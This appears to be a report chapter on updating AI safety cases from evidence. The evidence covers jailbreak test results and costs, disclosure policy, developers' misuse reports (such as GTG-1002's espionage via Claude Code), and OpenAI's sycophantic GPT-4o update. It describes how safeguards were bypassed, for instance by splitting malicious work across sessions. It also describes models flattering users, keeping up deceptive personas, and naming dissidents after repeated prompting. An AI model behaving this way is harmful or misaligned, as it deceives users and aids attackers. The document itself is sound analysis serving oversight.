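A model's refusals are only one of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring therefore have to stop the roughly one request in 12 that Astra doesn't refuse, and they may well do so. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol with combinations of publicly documented techniques and found no *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The two sets of attacks differ, so the results are only loosely comparable.

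iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so testers should repeat and vary a failed attack before dismissing it.

A technique's breadth matters because a serious attack usually takes several steps. If a task needs six answers and the technique obtains each one independently half the time, it obtains all six less than 2 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per answer, it obtains all six about 74 per cent of the time. An attacker who can retry will do better. Anthropic is most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

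Answers obtained through a jailbreak may still be wrong or too technical for a novice, but the developer cannot assume that the jailbreak made them less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the Institute's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. The developer should also check whether the model was refusing requests during the novice trial behind the capability claim. If it was, the refusals may explain why the novices got little help, and a public way around them undercuts the capability claim too.

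A fix for one attack can make an older one work again, so OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still cover them. A broad fix also blocks legitimate work. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" around dangerous cyber requests, which catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Fixing the system does not necessarily repair the safety argument.

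### Expert hours after publication

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit an already public weakness in one, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method for the other. The institute reports this as a 40-fold difference in effort and attributes it to extra safeguards that several companies had added.

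The improvement is real, since the stronger system withstood the methods that defeated the weaker one. But the 10-minute attack used a known method, while the seven-hour attack required discovering a new one. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might need only minutes. Attackers can discover a method or copy the easiest public one, whichever takes less effort, and the testers' logs in the example argument measure only the effort of discovery.

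Many people may search for attack methods at once. If testers needed 400 hours on average to find a method, 100 enthusiasts of similar skill who each search for four hours a week will together find about one a week, and any of them can post it. Automation makes testers' hours an even weaker measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program does the searching, an attacker may mainly need computing time.

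A figure for one kind of request is also a poor guide to another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer whose safety case concerns cyberattacks should not use the biology figure. It also should not expect a more capable model to be harder to attack, because the institute found almost no correlation between capability and resistance.

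FAR.AI used more than 60 public techniques to measure the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It was about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its test a floor, because a model with a clean result may still be vulnerable. The search included 1,000 random combinations of techniques per model, so by the rule of three, up to about 0.3 per cent of such combinations could work even if none did in the test. The test also doesn't cover unpublished techniques.

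A better safeguard claim would state the longest time that a public method keeps working. Suppose a working method appears every 50 days on average and the developer takes five days to block each one. Attackers would then have a working public method to copy about 10 per cent of the time. If the developer took one day, that share would fall to about 2 per cent. The example response claim covers only suspending accounts and switching off features, and blocking a new jailbreak may take much longer.

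### The withdrawal of SHA-1

For decades, cryptographers have had to revise security claims after new attacks were published. SHA-1, a hash function, turns a message of any length into a 160-bit digest. Digital signature schemes sign the digest rather than the message, so they rely on the claim that nobody can find a *collision*, two messages with the same digest. A fraudster who found one could get someone to sign a harmless contract, then attach the signature to a different contract with the same digest. Finding a collision by trial and error would take about 2^80 digests, because *n* digests form about *n*²/2 pairs and each pair matches with probability 1/2^160.

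Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) recounts that researchers described a still-theoretical collision attack on SHA-1 in 2005. In March 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for federal agencies, told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, time stamps and other uses that depend on collision resistance "as soon as practical", and to use the newer SHA-2 family for them after 2010. It still allowed SHA-1 for purposes such as generating random numbers. This was a careful revision because NIST withdrew only the claim weakened by the attack.

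Enforcement was much slower. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures in 2013, with limited exceptions. Its 2015 policy statement still told agencies that they "should stop using" SHA-1 for signatures. In February 2017, researchers from Google and the research institute CWI Amsterdam disclosed the first practical way to produce collisions, according to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022). Attacks on other uses then grew more severe, and in December 2022 NIST announced it would end the use of SHA-1 for all cryptographic protection by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the theoretical warning.

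Some of this delay was reasonable, because criminals could not immediately use a theoretical attack and agencies still had to verify old signatures. Agencies that met the original deadline, the end of 2010, were out of danger about six years before the practical collision. Letting the deadline slip for everyone else was a mistake, since the warning had been clear and replacements existed.

SHA-1 had 12 years between a warning and a working attack. AI developers will seldom get that long, because a published jailbreak usually comes with a demonstration. They also have less excuse for delay, since the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards in one place, whereas NIST had to move many agencies and products off SHA-1.

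### The catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities

The US government sets firmer deadlines for ordinary software flaws. In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) issued a directive creating a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Federal civilian agencies must fix each flaw by its listed date.

Severity alone had proved a poor guide to what was urgent. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that industry identified 18,358 new flaws in 2020 and classed 10,342 of them as critical or high severity, about 28 a day. The catalogue opened with almost 300, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA Releases Catalog of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Along With a Plan for Remediation* (2021). Tenable's *CISA Directive 22-01* counted 115 that agencies had to fix by 17 November, two weeks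 after the directive, or should already have fixed. Deadlines are typically 14 to 21 days, writes Newman, in *What Is CISA BOD 22-01?*

The rule works as a trigger because it depends on an observable fact instead of an argument about severity, and it sets a deadline. But it applies only after attackers have used the flaw and someone has noticed. This is a serious problem for an AI developer, because a developer that reviewed its safeguard claim only after observing misuse would be relying on its detection claim to start the review. If detection failed, the developer would also miss the safeguard's failure, as happened for six weeks with the fraud group.

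The developer could instead set two deadlines. After an attack is published, the developer would have, say, two days to test it on the complete system. If there were evidence that people were using the attack, the developer would have a short time to block it and would restrict access if it missed that deadline. When the possible harm is irreversible, the second deadline could start even without evidence of use.

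### Severity ratings and reporting programmes

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw a major model, Claude Fable 5. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, Quartz (2026) reports.

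Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels of jailbreak severity. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A public technique gets the highest score for ease of access, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a technique can therefore raise its severity rating even if the technique and the model haven't changed.

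OpenAI reported in September that it was defining a common rating system with industry partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released version 1.0 of such a system, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It has four scores from zero to three and covers much the same things as Anthropic's system. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

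Both scales measure the gain over what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if it works just as well as before. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the rating would be zero. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for judging urgency, but it also means that poor safeguards at one company can lower the ratings of jailbreaks at another, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere for $58.

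A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can still undermine a safety case, for example by showing that getting past the refusals takes minutes when the case claims it takes many hours. The developer should use the jailbreak's severity rating to decide how fast to respond, and the claims written in the safety case to decide what to revise.

Ratings are useful only if developers hear about attacks. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate new findings, and Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. For conventional software flaws, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the finder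 to keep the details private while it works on a fix.

### Disclosure and delay

Someone who finds a new attack method should normally report it privately at first, but with a date for publication, which should be earlier if others could easily find the method. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak immediately would pressure the developer into fixing it within five days, during which anyone could copy it. If the finder reports it privately instead, some attackers may still discover it themselves, and the expected harm per day is 5 per cent of what it would be after publication. Private reporting then does less harm if the fix takes less than 100 days. If the method is easy to rediscover and the figure is 25 per cent, the limit drops to 20 days.

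This calculation covers only one developer. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, and their developers need to know about it before attackers do. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about such weaknesses, but the Future of Life Institute notes that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Publication also lets customers and outside researchers check a safety claim that the developer might prefer not to re-examine. For that, they often need only the result, such as which safeguard failed and how long the attack took, and the finder can publish the result much sooner than the method.

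Delay helps less with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix the copies people already have. It can still give the developer time to warn people who run the model and to reconsider its next release.

A developer should revise its safety case even while an attack is confidential. A credible report puts the safeguard claim in doubt from the day the developer receives it. The developer should tell the people who approved the release at that point, even if it waits for a fix before telling the public.

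## Developers' reports of observed misuse

A published attack shows what someone could do to a model. Outsiders rely mostly on the developer of a hosted model for evidence of what people actually do with it, because the developer can see the traffic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish *threat intelligence reports*, which describe groups that misused their models, what the groups were trying to do and how the company responded.

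Anthropic's latest misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include Russian espionage, a network of fake dating apps, rocket guidance software for a group in Yemen, and virus research by users who accessed Claude through a covert reseller. A typical entry describes who the users probably were, what Claude did for them, what it refused and which accounts Anthropic banned. Many entries also list web domains or network addresses so that other companies can look for the same group.

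### How the reports have changed

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next one came ten months later. OpenAI has moved towards shorter and more frequent reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covered seven. Several later reports cover only one or two operations. OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them.

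Google's reports show most clearly how misuse has changed. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said in late 2025 that until that January, attackers had used Gemini mostly to save time. By November they were trying out new AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, announced the first program that Google believed criminals had developed with AI to attack a previously unknown software flaw. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), Google's November 2026 edition described a system that turned a newly released software patch into a working attack within hours and without human help.

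The companies find cases in different ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection software, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini and also on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Investigators who start from a victim's computers can find misuse that a model's own monitoring missed, so their cases are particularly useful for testing a detection claim.

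### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. The group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude Code carried out up to 90 per cent of the tactical steps, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, during which it banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

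If the account is accurate, it is strong evidence against any claim that the model's safeguards prevent serious cyber misuse. What it shows about capability is less clear. If every step takes equal effort, operators who do only one step in ten could run ten times as many campaigns with the same staff, but a state-sponsored group might have been able to carry out any one of those campaigns without AI. The account would therefore not refute the example argument's capability claim, which covers only novices.

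The ten days provide little evidence about detection, because they began when Anthropic first became suspicious. The example argument's detection claim is about the period before that, when the group was active and nobody had noticed.

Some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let others look for the group in their own records. The account of failed safeguards is fairly credible even without outside confirmation, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure. Outside confirmation matters more for claims about how capable the model was and how well the investigators did, which a company has more reason to emphasise. An outsider would need logs, or at least a definition of a "step", to check the 90 per cent figure.

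Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers this criticism. It lists technical traces for many cases, and some of its findings match those of other researchers. For example, Microsoft had already described how the Russian spies stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. But such evidence mainly confirms that a group existed and what it did to its victims, and it cannot show how much of the work the model did.

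### Evidence against safeguard and capability claims

A single well-documented case can refute a safeguard claim. In one case Anthropic reported, an Iranian user was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks across several sessions. The invented fraud group in the example argument split up its work in the same way. A developer whose testers looked for forbidden answers only within single conversations should therefore reconsider its safeguard claim, even if the misuse happened on another company's model.

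The dating apps exposed a similar weakness. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told the service was fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companionship app, and no individual conversation revealed the deception or how the operators made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress.

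Misuse cases can also support a safeguard claim, especially when attackers give up. Researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable to train their own model. They eventually switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Their switch is better evidence for Fable's safeguards than Anthropic's statement that it found no other misuse of Fable or of its Mythos models. Finding no other misuse could also mean that attackers were content with older models or that monitoring missed them.

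Refuting a capability claim takes more information, because readers need to know what the users could have done without the model. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14, partly through an undocumented WordPress flaw. Anthropic treats such cases as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This case would contradict the example argument's claim about novices if the hacktivist was a novice. But the report doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand, and someone who builds a custom scanner for stolen access keys may not have been a beginner.

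Anthropic tries to estimate *uplift*, meaning how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm a group did. The estimates are judgements by its own investigators. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic considers the help limited and mostly clerical, because its classifiers had confined the researcher to its weakest models. That is plausible, but a sceptical reader would want an outside virologist to read the messages.

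The groups' own records can also mislead investigators. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report asked OpenAI's models to find events they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims. Investigators who accepted such records would overstate both what the operators had achieved and how much the models had helped them.

### Why bans are weak evidence of good detection

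A developer would have 18 cases to report if it caught 90 per cent of 20 groups misusing its model, or 10 per cent of 180. The two reports could look identical, so readers can infer almost nothing from the number of cases about the share that the developer missed.

Developers also publish only some of the cases they detect. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has identified, and says that they are not typical. Selecting cases this way makes misuse look more elaborate than it usually is. The company can also leave out embarrassing cases, although the report does contain several. Misuse of open-weight models is mostly missing from the published cases, since it can take place on computers that no developer monitors.

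Larger counts of misuse add only a little to selected case studies. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a better sample for studying attackers' methods than a few chosen stories, but it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and people linked to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for trying to copy its models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). If that number doubled, the cause could be more copying, better detection or the same people opening more accounts.

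Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the most useful count in its report because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group of users, so Anthropic could repeat it every few months and look for a trend. It would also have to publish how many of the efforts were worrying, which the report gives only as "some".

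### Detection success or prevention failure

When a developer reports that it found and banned people for misuse, this may be evidence of good detection or poor prevention, and often both. How much the case supports the detection claim depends on how long the misuse lasted, who noticed it and whether the people came back. Anthropic's report gives these facts for some cases but not others.

| Case | Who noticed it | How long it lasted | After the ban |
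|---|---|---|---|
| Platform for virus researchers | Anthropic's biological classifier | Not stated | Operator returned within days |
| Hacktivist attacks on European politics | Not stated | A month on stolen access keys | Not stated |
| False claims about Moldova's president | Anthropic's internal detection | Until at least two months after the election | Not stated |
| Political posts in Kenya | OpenAI, which sent a tip | Not stated | Not stated |

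The Moldovan figure follows from the report's dates. A former editor at a Russian state outlet spread the claims before the election of 28 September 2025, but the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the ban came too late to protect the election. If the example developer had promised to find serious misuse within days, a case like this would refute its detection claim, even though its own staff had found the account.

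The hacktivist's use of stolen keys is a different problem because the keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, so the attacker's traffic was mixed with theirs. If the staff who posed as attackers in the example developer's drill all used their own accounts, the drill provides little evidence about an attacker who hides behind a real customer. Even a successful drill might not be enough, since one criminal group in the report went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

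The share of cases that outsiders find would be the most informative figure. Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were discovered through outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner network. But this fraction is not the share of operations that Anthropic misses, because nobody knows how many went undetected.

A developer could estimate the share of misusing groups its monitoring catches by comparing the groups it has banned with those outsiders have identified independently. Suppose outsiders identify 20 groups that misused the model, and the developer had already banned 12 of them. Its monitoring then catches about 60 per cent of groups, so if it has banned 90 in all, the true total is probably about 150. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second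 catch. The developer will overestimate the share it catches if both lists over-represent conspicuous groups, such as those that post on social media.

Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for virus researchers in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. In a case like this, the example developer's response claim, that it can suspend an account within hours, would still be true. But the claim supports the conclusion only if suspending an account stops the person behind it. Sometimes a ban cannot undo the harm even if the person never returns. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and the system now runs on local models that Anthropic cannot switch off.

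### Judgements that changed

Anthropic's September report mentions neither a safety case nor the Risk Reports that its scaling policy requires. In most entries, the company simply says it has used the findings to improve its safeguards. Google (2026) reports that it disabled accounts and strengthened its security controls and Gemini. These changes may well be good, but readers cannot tell which claim each company previously believed, or whether it still does.

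Vague claims make it harder to revise a safety argument after reports of misuse. Anthropic (2025) called its protections "generally effective" in an August report that also described people getting around them. A year later it conceded that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese surveillance operations. In one operation, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets. Both statements can be true, because "generally effective" doesn't specify how well the safeguards must work.

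Biology is the main exception. Two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, and the biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so these cases showed that it was designed for too narrow a threat, not that it was malfunctioning. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge a user's intent in such work, and that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

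Anthropic revises its judgement about safeguards here and lays out its evidence and reasoning. One customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. If only trusted users can safely have such help, the argument for offering it more widely needs re-examination. Anthropic doesn't pursue this consequence, and the report should have said which current models it affects.

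OpenAI has published test figures from before and after one repair to its safeguards. OKDiario reports that in OpenAI's own automated tests, attacks that tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. These figures show how far the old safeguards fell short, although an outside tester should confirm them.

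### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards. The Forum's members need to share this information because one company often sees only part of an operation. The dating apps, for example, used Claude to hold conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies and a third model to create pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work.

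A user blocked by one company can also turn to another company's model. The platform for virus researchers used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and its developers ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic's safeguards worked in those cases, but the researchers could still get help. A company that hears about such a diversion should re-examine its own safeguard claim, even if its monitoring has found nothing.

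Companies do share information directly. OpenAI's tip about Kenya led Anthropic to an operation on its own service, and Anthropic passed its findings on the dating apps to the other developers involved. The Forum's contribution is harder to judge. Its members may have good reasons to keep the details of live investigations private, but the Forum could publish how many warnings each member received and how many concerned groups the member had not yet found. Outsiders could then begin to estimate how much misuse each company misses.

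## User feedback and complaints

Developers monitor traffic for people who are trying to do harm. That monitoring will usually miss a user whom the model is harming, such as someone growing more convinced of a delusion, because nothing about the account looks criminal. Developers learn of such harm mainly from users, relatives, journalists and lawyers.

### What reaches a developer

| Channel | Who reports | Who does not | Likely bias |
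|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs up or down) | Users with an immediate reaction to an answer | People who discover a mistake weeks later | Towards pleasing answers |
| Written complaints | Annoyed or alarmed users | People who blame themselves or simply leave | Towards obvious faults |
| Support tickets | Customers who want something fixed | People who expect no remedy | Towards billing and outages |
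| Press reports | Journalists and people willing to talk to them | People with ordinary or embarrassing stories | Towards striking cases and famous products |
| Lawsuits | Injured people or their families, with a lawyer | People with small losses or little proof | Towards severe harm, often years late |
| Public incident databases | Volunteers and software that collect mainly news reports | Anyone whose case nobody published | Towards whatever the press covers |

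Ratings are plentiful but contain almost no information about what went wrong. Lawsuits are rarer but more detailed, and can bring months of conversation before a court. By October 2026, plaintiffs had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That number is almost useless as a measure of how common the harm was, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and few injured people sue. OpenAI is the defendant, but it makes a fair point that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

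Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, observes that a handful of alarming stories have shaped what the public knows about chatbot-related crises, and partly blames the companies' secrecy for how little else is known. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database have the same problem because they rely heavily on published stories. A developer that reads about a case in a newspaper and then finds it in a database still has only one piece of evidence. Reports that developers must file by law are a separate channel with its own definitions.

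### Four biases in the count

Some people never notice that a system harmed them. A job applicant won't know that a model ranked her below a weaker candidate, and a programmer may not discover for years that code a model suggested had a security hole. Mills Rodrigo mentions a father of three who became convinced, while using a chatbot, that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security. As long as he believed it, he had no reason to complain. Making complaints easier to submit would not help in any of these cases, so someone else has to examine the system's output.

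Harmful answers that users like are especially misleading for a developer that relies on ratings, because users rate them highly. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls a reckless business plan brilliant. Collecting more ratings then strengthens the mistaken conclusion that such answers are harmless. The user's relatives may notice the damage sooner than the user does, but they rarely have a way to report it.

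Even people who recognise a harm usually don't report it. The best measurements come from drug safety, where researchers can compare the side effects they find through intensive checks with those that doctors and others report voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82 and 98 per cent. Sixty reports could therefore mean about 330 reactions if 82 per cent go unreported, or 3,000 if 98 per cent do, so multiplying reports by a standard correction would give a very rough estimate.

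Severe reactions are not reliably reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 per cent reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported about 72 per cent of severe skin reactions. The 94 per cent figure may not apply to chatbots, which have no comparable reporting system and whose harms are often harder to recognise. But it shows how many cases can go unreported even when trained professionals are supposed to report them.

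Publicity changes how many people report harm. If 1 per cent of harmed users complain in an ordinary month and 5 per cent complain after a television programme describes the same harm, complaints rise fivefold although the product is no more dangerous. Lawsuits can also surge. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court had combined several ChatGPT cases into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file a number of new ones. The timing of those filings depends on the lawyers' work as well as on when anyone was harmed. A surge may still reveal real, previously unreported cases, so the developer should investigate them without treating their number as evidence of a trend.

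### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that word for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this behaviour mainly to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the decision to release the update.

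OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

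An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer as strongly as user ratings favour a flattering one. Training then favours the honest answer as long as the main signal has more than half the weight. If that weight starts at 60 per cent, a change that lowers it to 52 per cent does no visible damage. Neither does a second change of the same size when it is tested separately. Together, the two changes lower the weight to 44 per cent, and training starts to favour flattery.

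OpenAI did test the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which run prepared questions through a model before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

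The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves. Some said that the new model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the test results were favourable and users in the test had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

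The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, user preferences and product usage. The update had added those same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied slogans praising hunger. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user objected that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". The programmer Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

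By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's accounts do not separate the influence of the complaints from that of its own monitoring. Even so, within a weekend users had identified in written complaints a fault that the ratings had obscured.

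OpenAI's decision to release the update depended on the claim that an update users like also behaves well towards them. That claim failed, and OpenAI had not set it out in a safety case. The ratings were probably accurate, since many users did like the model. The complaints and the testers' unease were undercutting defeaters, because they gave reasons to doubt that approval was evidence of good behaviour. The complaints also rebutted the narrower claim that the update followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

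The testers' unease was weak evidence of a fault, but it was probably still enough to justify delaying the update. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by waiting another week, while a fault could have affected the about 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch review. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions and the A/B test results look good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to an early trial and announce small updates more clearly. Willison, who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

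These changes address the failed claim directly, because good ratings alone can no longer decide a launch. But OpenAI did not specify how much unease among testers would stop a launch, so decision-makers could still dismiss it. Its first account also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should catch flattery that users soon tire of, but not dependence or delusions that they remain happy with.

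### Measuring crises instead of waiting for complaints

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Six months later it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often conversations contain signs of a crisis. OpenAI defined these signs in written guides and had outside mental health experts review the definitions.

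| Category | What OpenAI counted | Users in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a related mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | For users, explicit signs of potential planning or intent; for messages, explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

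Platformer calculated that, with ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages meant about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group. Gomez and colleagues used a figure of about 500,000 for psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking together, which is close to the size of the first group alone.

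Such estimates include people who would never complain, but they depend on software to detect rare conversations. Its false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with the example developer's classifier. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of users, false alarms could account for the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI did not publish error rates with the estimates. It also warned that later figures might not be comparable, because its definitions and tools would change.

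A larger limitation is that these percentages describe users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people in distress would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. A safety claim needs the share of such conversations in which the model responded badly. OpenAI estimated that bad responses, as its guides defined them, had fallen by 65 per cent in the first two categories and about 80 per cent in the third, compared with the GPT-5 version of August 2025. It gave no starting rate for real traffic. A 65 per cent fall could be from 20 to 7 per cent of responses or from 1 to 0.35 per cent, and these would support very different safety claims.

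OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the error rates in its tests do not represent normal traffic, because the tests concentrate on cases that existing models handled badly. On difficult mental health conversations, the new model complied with the guides 92 per cent of the time and the previous one 27 per cent. Clinicians who compared responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

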